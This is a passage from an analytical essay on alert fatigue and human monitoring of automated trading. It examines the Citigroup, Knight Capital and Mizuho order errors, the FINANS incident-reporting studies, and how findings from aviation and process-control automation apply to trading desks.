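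The trader said that traders often received this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This is about the closest example of alert fatigue on a trading desk in the public record. The pop-up was familiar and usually had a harmless explanation, and the trader dismissed it when it mattered. However, the trader gave this explanation after the event, and the PRA doesn't report how often the pop-up appeared. A trader who had never seen it might also have closed it, because a message about price limits doesn't sound like an emergency.

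Applying this to May 2022 requires some inference. The desk was the same and every warning still went into a single pop-up, but the regulators don't say whether the trader was the same or how often the pop-up still appeared 18 months later. Market data really were missing that morning, so a trader used to data problems could easily have assumed the pop-up was reporting another one. This is a guess, because neither notice describes the trader's thinking in any detail.

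Citigroup was poorly placed to determine whether the trader had overridden the soft blocks out of habit. In August 2020, its internal auditors found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate in two of its European systems, including the one the trader used in 2022. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. Compliance reviewers repeated the criticism that October. An override rate of 99% on ordinary days would make habit a much more convincing explanation than a rate of 30% would, but neither regulator published a rate.

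The law firm Linklaters, in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, suggests that the interface may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, and compares the pop-up to the terms and conditions of an online service. The inference is sensible, but the regulators did not draw it. They found that traders could click through the pop-up too easily, which would be a fault even for a trader seeing it for the first time.

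### What the monitoring desks saw

The 284 alerts that arrived from 08:56:40 each reported an order above $25m. They didn't block any orders, but the monitoring screen showed that all the alerts came from one trader on one desk. The PRA concluded that if staff had escalated the alerts, someone could have told the trader and the firm could have cancelled the trade immediately.

The person covering the screen belonged to the electronic execution desk, which usually handled orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from internal desks. The desk that normally did this work was short of staff, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. As share prices fell, clients began to ask the electronic execution desk what was happening. Its staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause, although the evidence was on their own monitoring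 screen. They learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

The desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, which is an alarm flood by any standard in the process industries. But the flood was very short, and the trader did not cancel until almost 14 minutes later. The desk could have seen that hundreds of very large orders had come from the same person without reading every alert.

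During those minutes, controls inside the execution system also suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163bn. These suspensions appeared on the monitoring screen, but the desk did not raise them either.

Unfamiliar work and competing demands explain this failure better than alert fatigue does. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers also missed automation failures when they had other tasks to perform, and dealing with many worried clients is a demanding task. The regulators don't say how many large-order alerts the desk normally received, or whether the person covering looked at the screen. Fatigue could have contributed if $25m alerts were common and harmless, but the notices don't show that they were.

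A separate risk-control team watched for signs of disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that it should have considered, so the team saw only eight. Its email at 09:31 reached the electronic execution desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The team was slow, but the 226 filtered alerts could not have caused alert fatigue, because its members never received them. Filtering is an obvious way to protect people from too many alerts, but here it removed most of the evidence of how large the problem was.

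The trader found the mistake by chance after opening a risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected the firm to have a position of about $1.1bn that would gain if share prices rose. The screen instead showed an $800m position, concentrated in European shares and growing quickly, that would gain if prices fell. The trader then went back to the order and saw the error.

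### What else had gone wrong at Citigroup

The PRA describes two more incidents in which alerts failed, and neither involved people who had stopped caring about them.

In May 2018, a client wanted to transfer about 3.5 million shares in one company. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its limit of €20m. Staff on the electronic execution desk saw the alert for the rejected purchase, split the order in two and sent the first part back in time for the closing auction. They didn't see the alert for the rejected sale until the auction was over. Buying two million shares with no sale to balance them pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7m when the price fell back the next morning.

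The monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, so the staff worked through them one after another, as a conscientious person would with an unsorted list. The system also didn't link the purchase to the sale, and the trader hadn't told the staff that the two orders belonged together.

The faulty order of May 2021 generated 600 child orders a second but set off no alert at Citigroup. The exchange noticed abnormal behaviour at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders by 14:45, after the system had generated 1,066,493 of them. Four months earlier, Citigroup's engineers had switched off some duplicate checks, and a bug had also disabled the check for repeated orders. Without these checks, staff could not take the absence of alerts as a sign that orders were normal.

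Citigroup had also loosened an automatic control that suspended an order when the share's price moved too far from its starting level. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, because the pandemic had made prices much more volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident on 2 May 2022. The higher threshold presumably prevented many needless suspensions in 2020. During the accident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have stopped more of the selling.

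A hard block on the total value of a basket could have made the outcome depend less on the trader's attention. Citigroup's London desk had no such block, but its equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4bn, less than a hundredth of the size of the mistaken basket. The accident cost Citigroup $48m in trading losses. The FCA (2024) fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for agreeing to settle.

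### Knight Capital: emails that did not look like alerts

In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the Knight accident to Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. Some early accounts, written before the SEC's findings, blamed test software.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which began on 1 August 2012. Its engineers wrote new code for its router, which also split parent orders into child orders. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

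The reused setting therefore still activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and did not retest the rest of the function. Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., after the router had begun processing some early orders, when an internal system started emailing a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as system alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

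The wording probably made the emails harder to recognise as warnings. Anyone who opened one would have needed to know the name of a function that Knight had not used for nine years. "Disabled" may even have sounded reassuring, since an obsolete function ought to be disabled. This is only a possible reading, as the SEC doesn't discuss how staff would have understood the phrase.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing the 212 customer orders that caused the losses. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight's router sent millions of orders and made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15bn it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460m.

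Senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up at the opening in an account whose limit was $2m. But their main risk-monitoring screen did not display that limit or produce automatic alerts, so a viewer had to remember it. The screen also lagged during heavy trading, which made its figures inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one had come from.

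Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Its technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and Power Peg then became active on those servers too.

Even then, staff did not use the emails to diagnose the fault, although the emails contained its name. This is the strongest evidence against boredom or inattention as the explanation, because by 9:35 people were alert and urgently looking for a cause. Either nobody in the room thought of the emails or nobody understood their significance.

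Alert fatigue at Knight is mostly an assumption. The SEC (2013) found that staff "generally" did not review such messages, which implies that they had received similar ones before. They may have learned that the messages were useless, or they may never have had a reason to open them. The SEC does not report how many earlier emails there were, and nobody seems to have had the job of reading them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the accident. Knight agreed to pay $12m without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC described as its first case under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

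### Mizuho Securities: a warning that appeared "from time to time"

On 8 December 2005, shares in the staffing company J-Com traded for the first time on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A client asked Mizuho to sell one share at ¥610,000. At 9:27:56, a Mizuho employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1 each, about 42 times as many shares as the company had issued.

The employee sent the order despite a warning on the screen. Sumida's *MIZUHO Securities Co., Ltd. vs. Tōkyō Stock Exchange*, a German translation of the later appeal judgment, gives the warning's wording as "beyond price limit".

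Mizuho discovered the mistake quickly. The most detailed chronology, in the Japanese case note *ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (東城, 2010), records that a different employee tried to cancel the order at 9:29:21, 85 seconds after it went in. A bug in the exchange's software prevented the cancellation. The selling ended at 9:37:08, when Mizuho entered a purchase large enough to absorb the rest of the order. Mizuho later paid about ¥40.7bn to settle the trades.

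The idea that the employee ignored the warning because such warnings were common comes from the firm itself. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005), published two days after the accident, quotes a spokesman as saying that the warning "shows up from time to time, so the staffer must have ignored it carelessly". The words "must have" show that the spokesman was guessing at the employee's reasons. Warnings that appear "from time to time" are also far less frequent than the hundreds of alarms a day that operators at the Longford gas plant received.

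In 2009, the Tokyo District Court ruled on Mizuho's claim against the exchange, with a different emphasis. According to 東城's summary of the judgment, the employee sent the order without checking what the warning meant. Mizuho had distributed a manual, which this employee hadn't read, but it had never told its staff how to respond to warnings. It also didn't require a second person to check orders that triggered warnings. The court considered both the employee and the firm seriously careless.

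These findings suggest that the employee may not have understood the warning, which is different from having learned to distrust it, though both can happen together. Someone who sees an unexplained message every few weeks and clicks past it without consequences will probably conclude that it doesn't matter. But the summary of the judgment doesn't include how often warnings appeared, which would be needed to support this explanation.

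The spokesman's version also suited Mizuho better than the court's did, because an employee who carelessly dismisses a familiar warning bears most of the blame, whereas a firm is at fault if it never explains its warnings to the people who receive them.

In a third version, the Nihon Keizai Shimbun (2005), Japan's main business newspaper, reported that the employee was said to have "overlooked" the warning signs. It said employees had also overlooked on-screen cautions in two accidents in 2001. The broker UBS Warburg offered 610,000 shares in the advertising company Dentsu at ¥16 each instead of 16 shares at ¥610,000, and Deutsche Securities entered an order for 90,000 Isuzu shares as 90 million.

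Three similar accidents at three firms within about four years make it less likely that Mizuho's employee was unusually careless, but they don't show how often such warnings worked.

It is unclear from the case note which price limit the warning referred to. Exchanges in Japan normally limit how far a share's price can move in a day, but no limit applied to J-Com until its first price had been set. If similar warnings also appeared on correct orders for newly listed shares, Mizuho's staff would have had good reason to dismiss them, and alert fatigue would be much more plausible. Nobody appears to have established whether this happened.

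The exchange's own monitoring worked better at first. It assigned one person to watch each newly listed share until it had a price, and by 9:28 that person had noticed a dramatic change in the balance of orders. The exchange telephoned Mizuho less than two minutes after the order arrived. It then waited for Mizuho to cancel and kept checking what the firm intended, while the number of shares sold rose to three times the number in existence. The court decided that the exchange could have halted trading by 9:35.

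The Japan Times (2009) reported that the court ordered the exchange to pay about ¥10.7bn of the ¥41.5bn that Mizuho had claimed. The court put 70% of the fault on the exchange and 30% on Mizuho, but it applied this split only to losses on trades after 9:35, so Mizuho bore about three quarters of the total. The Tokyo High Court largely upheld the ruling in 2013, according to the Japanese legal commentary *システム開発・運用と重過失* (弥永, 2013).

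### Would a newcomer have done better?

If alert fatigue caused an accident, someone who had never seen the warnings before should have been more likely to act on them. Imagining how such a newcomer would have responded in each case can't replace data, but it helps distinguish accidents caused by alert fatigue from those with other causes.

At Citigroup, a box full of messages about $50m orders would probably have startled a newcomer, who might have pressed "Cancel all" or asked a colleague. But the misleading value field would have reassured a newcomer too, and the box was easy to get past. At Mizuho, an untrained newcomer might have asked what the warning meant, or might have assumed that the system would reject an order that was really wrong. At Knight, a newcomer would have made no difference unless someone had first told them to read the emails and explained what Power Peg was.

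| Case | Main obstacle to a response | Evidence of earlier warnings that needed no action | Alert fatigue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citigroup trader, November 2020 | A familiar pop-up | The trader said that traders received it frequently | Best supported, though without a count |
| Citigroup trader, May 2022 | 711 warnings behind one override button, after a misleading check | The 2020 incident on the same desk | Plausible |
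| Citigroup monitoring desk, May 2022 | Unfamiliar duties and calls from clients | None | Assumed |
| Knight staff, August 2012 | Emails that nobody was responsible for reading | Staff generally did not review such messages | Assumed |
| Mizuho employee, December 2005 | A warning that the firm had never explained | A spokesman's remark two days later | Possible, but weakly supported |

The number of warnings in an incident is a poor guide to whether alert fatigue was involved. The PRA quoted one message from the 2020 pop-up, and that message is better evidence of alert fatigue than the 711 warnings of 2022 or Knight's 97 emails. The relevant number is how many similar warnings the person had seen on ordinary days, but investigators who start from an accident tend to collect the warnings from the day it happened.

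## How often do traders catch errors in time?

Nobody can yet say how often traders catch errors in time. The best data come from one commodity trading firm, whose staff reported their own and each other's mistakes for several years. In one batch of reports, someone or something had caught 70% of the errors before they did damage, and in a later batch, 96%. Neither figure shows what share of all errors were caught, because the reports leave out errors nobody noticed and probably many that somebody quietly fixed.

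The reports are still useful, because they mostly describe minor mistakes and often include how the mistake came to light.

### A reporting form on the trading floor

In 2012 Meghan Leaver, who worked at the firm, kept seeing the same kinds of incident, but the firm had no way to collect or learn from them. Leaver persuaded senior management to try a reporting system and developed it as doctoral research, supervised by the psychologist Tom Reader. It drew on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and engineers confidentially report mistakes and near misses, and on similar systems in hospitals and railways. *Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016) describes the system, named the Financial Incident Analysis System (FINANS), as the first of its kind in trading.

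Traders, risk staff and support staff could all file a report through a web page. Reporting was voluntary, and anonymous unless the person chose to give a name. The form asked for the dates the incident arose and ended, the teams that caused and raised it, the type of risk, and an account in the reporter's own words. Leaver's thesis, *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (2017), explains that the form attributed incidents to teams rather than individuals to reduce the fear of blame.

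A specialist then read each account and assigned it to one or more of six categories:

- situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next
- teamwork
- decision making
- leadership
- slips and lapses, such as typing an extra digit or forgetting a step
- the human–computer interface, which includes faulty software and poor training in using it

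Each category contains more specific codes. Under situation awareness, for example, the coder can choose attention, gathering information, interpreting information or anticipation.

Leaver and Reader wanted trading staff to be able to do this coding without a psychologist, so they tested whether 19 of them would agree when coding 20 incidents after an hour and a half of training. The staff's agreement beyond chance was 0.84 out of a possible 1 for the six categories but only 0.45 for the specific codes. Their categories also closely matched those chosen by two experts (0.87).

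Trading staff can tell a teamwork problem from a typing error, but are much less consistent in identifying the kind of teamwork problem. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had picked incidents in which at least one category was evident. Nobody chose the codes for monitoring other people's work or for noise and distraction, so the test can't show whether staff would agree on those.

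### What went wrong in 750 incidents

Between January 2013 and January 2015, staff filed about 750 usable reports, equal to roughly 1% of the firm's transactions. Leaver coded all of them and Reader coded half as a check. Slips and lapses contributed to 61% of the incidents, problems with situation awareness to 51%, teamwork to 40% and the human–computer interface to 23%. Many incidents had several codes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

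Attention was the most common specific code, with 213 incidents, or 28% of the total. The code covers poor concentration on any task, so it can't be used to count vigilance failures. Leaver and Reader illustrate it with someone who swapped the price and the volume when entering a trade, which is a careless action rather than a failure to notice a signal while watching.

Two less common codes are more relevant here. "System detection" covers 40 incidents (5%), and its example is a system that failed to send timely and accurate reports of breached limits. Anyone who took the absence of a report to mean that no limit had been breached would have been misled. "Monitor activity" covers 29 incidents (4%), and its example is staff who made too little use of daily reports showing how close trading was to its limits. Automation complacency may explain this, or the staff may have been busy.

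FINANS has no code for a warning that someone saw and dismissed, and none of the example incidents in Leaver's tables involves a pop-up. If a trader clicked through a soft block, the coder might have classified the incident under attention, routine task or procedure, depending on how the reporter described it. Alert fatigue could therefore have been common at this firm without showing up in the results.

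One example in the thesis does show a fault going unnoticed for days. A trader changed a shared file of freight prices without telling the middle office, the staff who check the firm's risks and valuations. This made the middle office's estimate of profit and loss wrong. Because the position was small, the error made little difference to the total, and nobody noticed until the two sets of prices had drifted obviously apart. A faulty algorithm that loses slightly too much each day could escape notice in the same way.

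The clearest example in Leaver's thesis of someone failing to monitor automation is from aviation. Leaver reprints a pilot's report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model of what such systems can collect. The pilot had relied on the autopilot while reading charts, and the aircraft came within seconds of stalling. No account of a trading incident in the thesis is as clear about what the person was looking at instead of the automation.

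The codes are also interpretations of what happened. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) warns that the label "human error" tends to hide deeper problems in a system. For example, a trader who exceeds a limit because the breach report arrived late could easily be counted as inattentive.

### What caught the errors

The second study, *Near misses in financial trading* (2018) by Leaver, Reader and Griffiths, looked at near misses, which are errors that staff or systems caught in time to prevent a loss. According to the thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, the researchers started with 1,042 reports from January 2014 to January 2016. They set aside 42 failures, in which nobody caught the error in time, and coded the remaining 1,000 for what caused the error and what caught it.

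| Category | Contributed to the error | Helped to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slips and lapses | 52% | 0.2% |
| Human–computer interface | 21% | 15% |
| Teamwork | 21% | 65% |
| Situation awareness | 13% | 46% |
| Leadership | 11% | 2% |
| Decision making | 1% | 1% |

Teamwork, situation awareness or both helped to catch 898 of the 1,000 errors. But "teamwork" is a broad label. About half of the teamwork cases (340) fell under "roles and responsibilities", which often meant that someone whose job was to check the figures had checked them. In one example from the thesis, a member of the middle office entered a contract's price formula incorrectly, and a colleague found the mistake the next day when taking over the work and checking it.

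In another example, the middle office found a £93,000 difference between the database and an independent manual calculation during its morning checks, and asked the systems team why. The firm's trading software had crashed and gone back to out-of-date settings. The previous day's data would have made the fault easier to find, but the system had already overwritten it.

Attention helped to catch 123 errors, and gathering information helped to catch 161. Only 84 were coded as detected by the system. The human share of the catches is probably smaller than it appears in the log, because people are more likely to report an error that a colleague had to investigate. If a trader types an impossible price and a hard block rejects it, the trader will probably just retype it and not fill in a form. Automatic checks may stop thousands of errors this way without anyone reporting them.

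The coding is also less certain than the percentages suggest. A second person coded a quarter of the near misses, and agreement on what caught the error was 0.50 for teamwork and 0.55 for situation awareness. Leaver's thesis calls scores in this range "good", while the 2016 paper calls them "moderate".

Comparing the two studies gives another reason for caution. They came from the same firm and overlapped by a year, yet problems with situation awareness contributed to 51% of the incidents in the first and 13% in the second. The second study covered only near misses, but that can't explain the whole drop. Even if all of the roughly 225 failures in the first study had involved such problems, about 30% of its near misses would have involved them too. Either the firm's errors changed a great deal or the coders came to use the category differently.

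### Why the reports cannot give a miss rate

The firm caught 70% of the errors in the first study's reports and 96% of those in the second's. The way reports were selected is a more likely explanation for the difference than a sudden improvement, although such an improvement is possible. The second study's 42 failures are 4% of its 1,042 reports, but the thesis lists being "a near miss event" among its criteria for including a report, so the selection may have removed other failures. If both sets of reports were complete, at least 183 of the first study's 225 failures would have to have happened in 2013, followed by no more than 42 in the next two years.

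Complete sets of reports would still not be complete sets of errors. To work out the true catch rate, the firm would need to know how many errors its staff and systems caught (C) and how many they missed (M):

catch rate = C ÷ (C + M)

The log contains only the near misses (errors caught in time) and failures that somebody reported. The first study has about 525 near misses and 225 failures. The table uses invented reporting shares to show how the true catch rate depends on how many of each went unreported.

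| Catches reported | Misses reported | True catches | True misses | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | All | 525 | 225 | 70% |
| Half | Half | 1,050 | 450 | 70% |
| A tenth | All | 5,250 | 225 | 96% |
| All | A quarter | 525 | 900 | 37% |

Underreporting biases the estimate unless it affects catches and misses equally, and there is little reason to expect that it does. People may not bother to report an error they fixed in ten seconds. They may also prefer not to report one that cost money, even anonymously, in an industry that Leaver and Reader describe as hostile to admitting error. Errors that nobody noticed also go unreported. These biases work in opposite directions, so 70% could be too high or too low.

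A miss rate for monitoring needs a different denominator, the number of occasions when there was something to notice. Suppose a firm's log contains 20 incidents in which a trader ignored a genuine alert. If the traders received 200 genuine alerts over the period, they missed 10% of them. If they received 20,000, they missed 0.1%, but the log would look the same. Casner and Schooler could calculate that their pilots missed 25% of callouts because they knew that 142 had come due. FINANS counts transactions, but it doesn't count alerts, checks or hours spent watching.

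The same gap makes it impossible to tell how much inattention contributes to errors. Attention problems appear in 28% of the incidents, but that figure must be compared with how often traders were inattentive when nothing went wrong. If traders were inattentive during 28% of all their transactions, inattention would have made no difference to the risk of an incident. If they were inattentive during only 5%, an incident would have been more than seven times as likely when they were inattentive as when they were attentive.

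FINANS also can't be used to detect a vigilance decrement. Leaver designed the form to record roughly what time of day an error happened, but not how long the person had been at work. The researchers didn't examine stress or fatigue either.

All the data come from one firm, where Leaver was a senior risk analyst. As the researcher, Leaver also trained the staff, wrote the monthly feedback and coded every incident. Leaver discusses this openly and points out that an insider learns things colleagues might not tell a stranger. But a risk analyst may see the value of risk checks more readily than a trader or programmer would.

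Leaver proposes extending FINANS to other firms, and *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) argues for incident reporting to financial regulators around the world. Reports from more firms would show whether this firm was typical. Calculating a miss rate would still require a count of what went right, or at least of the alerts and checks.

### Are traders the last line of defence?

*Near misses in financial trading* concludes that situation awareness and teamwork appear to be important as a "last line" of defence, whatever caused the error. The paper connects this with Safety-II, an approach that studies how people keep things going right as well as how they fail. The conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the evidence that people miss signals during long watches, and that even experienced pilots let their minds wander.

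The study's design partly explains this finding. The study included only errors that a person or system had caught, and the people who caught them often filled in the form themselves. It was therefore very likely to find that people are important for catching errors, but it couldn't show how many errors they missed.

Better checking can reduce losses only by catching errors that currently get through, which are the 42 failures and an unknown number that never reached the log. The data therefore don't support Leaver's conclusion that training people to catch errors could improve safety by up to 65%, compared with at most 20% from preventing teamwork problems. Leaver bases these limits on the 65% of errors that teamwork catches and the roughly 20% that teamwork problems cause, but staff had already caught that 65%. The 65% is more useful as a warning of how much protection a firm might lose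 if it disrupted its staff's checks, although another check might still catch some of the same errors.

This supports Leaver's more modest concern that automating daily profit-and-loss calculations or moving risk staff to another city could remove opportunities to spot mistakes. The person who found the £93,000 difference had an independent calculation to compare with the database. A firm that produced both numbers with the same software to save time might never see a difference between them.

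The rest of the explanation is that the people in these reports were mostly not doing vigilance tasks. They compared two figures at a set time, took over a colleague's work or processed a trade that somebody else had entered. They had a reason to look and usually something to compare, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had to wait for a signal that could come at any time. People who are bad at waiting for a signal can still be good at checking, so the FINANS evidence doesn't contradict the laboratory evidence. It mainly suggests that a second person with a definite job can make up for the first person's lapse.

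Such checks work only if there is time for them. The firm traded contracts such as forwards, swaps and options on energy and other commodities, making about 37,500 transactions a year, or some 150 per working day. In the published examples, people typed in the deals, confirmed them by email and corrected them hours or days later. An algorithm can leave far less time. In Citigroup's May 2022 accident, the trader found the mistake while checking a colleague's booking, the kind of catch that FINANS records, but the algorithm had already been selling for ten minutes.

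## Do findings from cockpits and control rooms apply to trading desks?

Findings from cockpits and control rooms probably apply fairly well to how traders pay attention, but poorly to how quickly a trading fault does damage. The case for applying them rests mainly on a 1983 argument about automation, which two researchers extended to high-frequency trading 30 years later. Neither paper contains data on how traders monitor their algorithms.

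### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what work automation leaves for people to do. Most of the examples came from process plants and some from aircraft. One of the remaining jobs looks easy, because the operator only has to watch the automatic controls and call a supervisor if they go wrong. Bainbridge argued that people can't do even this job properly:

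1. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm with a sound therefore has to look for rare faults.
2. Alarms can fail too, so somebody has to notice when the alarm system isn't working. The operator is a poor candidate, because people don't monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.
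3. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
4. An operator who does look needs to know what the process should be doing at that moment, which takes special training or special displays.
5. The computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account. The operator can't check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they seem broadly acceptable.
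6. The designers may have automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough. If the operator and the computer then disagree, it is unclear which of them to believe.

Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from Mackworth, whose participants got worse at the task after half an hour but could still do it, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. The rest of the argument holds without a strict limit, because a person who misses even a quarter of rare faults needs an alarm, and somebody has to check the alarm.

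Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. On a trading desk, one algorithm might keep buying by mistake while a second hedges each purchase. The firm's overall risk would look normal while its trading costs mounted.

### The extension to high-frequency trading

Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, applied Bainbridge's ironies of automation to high-frequency trading. They expect traders to have trouble paying attention to a nearly unchanging display for more than 30 minutes. They also repeat Bainbridge's question about who monitors the alarms.

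They note that a person takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light, while the fastest trades at the time took about 10 microseconds. A system trading at that speed could make 15,000 to 20,000 trades before its supervisor pressed a key.

All of this is argument by analogy. The 30-minute figure comes from Bainbridge, and ultimately from Mackworth's clock test, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence of a half-hour limit.

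Knight Capital, one of Baxter and Cartlidge's main examples, also fits their argument badly. Senior staff there soon saw the growing position but couldn't tell where it came from. Baxter and Cartlidge, writing before the SEC published its findings, said that Knight's traders had no idea anything was wrong. The case fits a different point in Bainbridge's paper, that someone who hasn't been controlling a process knows little about its current state and needs time to find out.

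### A fifth of a second and 45 minutes

An attentive person can cut short a fault that runs for minutes, although no one can stop the first bad trades. This difference matters a great deal in the two best-documented cases. The table assumes the damage built up at a constant rate.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 45 minutes | Almost 14 minutes |
| Total | More than $460m lost | $1.4bn of shares sold |
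| In the first fifth of a second | About $34,000 | About $340,000 |
| In the first two minutes | About $20m | About $200m |

Human reaction time explains almost none of the damage at Knight or Citigroup. If the damage had built up at a steady pace, stopping each fault after two minutes would have prevented about 95% of Knight's loss and about 85% of Citigroup's unwanted selling. The real figures would differ because the pace varied and because losses also depend on how prices move while a firm holds unwanted shares.

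A single trade takes ten microseconds, which can be much shorter than the average gap between trades. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so roughly 300 went through in a fifth of a second.

Some events are over before anyone can react. Baxter and Cartlidge describe research on "fractures", very large price swings that happen within a second. They also point out that prices in the Flash Crash stabilised only after an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds.

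Bainbridge had already made a similar distinction. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. Knight's and Citigroup's faults fall in between, since they lasted long enough for a person to act, but the time spent working out what to do was very expensive.

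### How similar are the jobs?

Pilots supervise systems that are probably far more reliable than trading algorithms. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* warns that operators tend to overtrust systems that fail once in 10 million hours. An operator who worked 2,000 hours a year would see such a failure once every 5,000 years on average.

There seems to be no published fault rate for trading algorithms, but it must be much higher than in aviation. According to Baxter and Cartlidge, traders typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks. By contrast, one aviation data link took 30 years to go from an idea in 1975 to a requirement for some flights in Europe.

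More frequent faults in the automation should make traders more alert than pilots. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people working manually. But *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering didn't depend on the automation's reliability, so a less reliable algorithm may not stop a trader from daydreaming.

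Traders may also have many more systems to watch. An airline crew supervises one aircraft, whereas Seyfert found that most automated trading systems consist of hundreds of algorithms. If 200 algorithms each develop a serious fault once in five years, their supervisor will face 40 faults a year. Faults that frequent should keep the supervisor expecting trouble. But having so many algorithms leaves little time for each, since an hour divided evenly among 200 is 18 seconds each.

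Traders who write code while their algorithms run resemble the volunteers who missed automation failures because they were busy with other tasks. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that people with a heavy workload may miss failures because they stop tracking how well the automation performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. A trader absorbed in new code might go on trusting an algorithm that started malfunctioning last week. This is a conjecture, because the participants in that study had only one task.

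Harm usually grows faster in trading. Chemistry limits the speed of many industrial processes, and at Milford Haven more than four hours passed between the lightning storm and the explosion. A trading algorithm has no such limit, so each minute of inattention can cost more. But a trader can often stop an algorithm within seconds, while a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in flight. Stopping may leave a position unhedged, though that is usually easier to deal with than a stalled aircraft.

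Traders' pay often depends on results, which gives them a strong reason to watch profit and loss but much less reason to question an algorithm that is unexpectedly profitable. Baxter and Cartlidge add that traders have a vested interest in exploiting any anomalies they spot, so one firm may profit from another's fault. Pilots don't profit from another crew's mistakes, and their own mistakes put them in physical danger. It is unclear whether money would prevent a vigilance decrement. Urging Mackworth's participants to be attentive had no effect, but financial incentives may work differently.

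Airliners carry two pilots who sit side by side and have separate duties. RTS 6 also requires a second watcher for trading algorithms, but this person works in the risk function and may be in another room, watching many other desks. If two watchers each miss a quarter of events, as Casner and Schooler's monitoring pilots did, both will miss only one event in 16, but only if their lapses are independent, which they won't be if both are waiting for the same alert.

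Airlines also learn more from one another's accidents, because independent agencies investigate them and publish their findings. Trading firms have commercial reasons for secrecy. Lange describes traders who used inside information about the design of algorithms at Citadel, a large American investment firm, to trick those algorithms with orders that the traders cancelled before they could be filled. A frank incident report might give competitors similar clues.

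This secrecy could affect attention as well as learning. If 50 firms each have one serious fault in ten years, a trader who hears about all of them is reminded five times a year on average that algorithms fail, while a trader who hears only about their own firm's faults may go a decade without a reminder.

The analogy works best for dedicated operators who step in when a largely automatic system fails, such as the "anti-traders" one executive described to Beunza and colleagues. It is weaker for traders who also program. They probably know their algorithms better and have more small faults to find, but they also have more work to distract them.

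### Bound to the system or complacent?

Baxter and Cartlidge expect traders to lose touch with a system they can't follow. Seyfert, who also builds on Bainbridge, thinks instead that the system's many screens and sounds bind traders to it more closely.

Seyfert's case rests partly on Bainbridge's remark that operators come into the control room early to get a "feel" for the process, which Seyfert takes as a hint of how people become attuned to their machines. The remark is weak support for the idea that people who supervise automation have this feel. Bainbridge was describing manual operators, and used the example to show that people who no longer control a process lack the feel when they suddenly have to take over.

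*The ironies of human factors* (2025) gives a better reason to take Seyfert's view seriously. It criticises specialists for treating variability in human performance as a liability, and argues that few of their own solutions would work without that variability. For example, the head of trading who ran in from the next office after hearing a large sale was not following a fixed monitoring schedule, and a study that counted only lapses would have missed this contribution.

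Seyfert's account and the complacency account could both be true of the same trader, because complacency depends on how often people check, regardless of how attached they feel. A trader might listen to every trade and worry all day without once opening the panel that shows the state of the data feeds.

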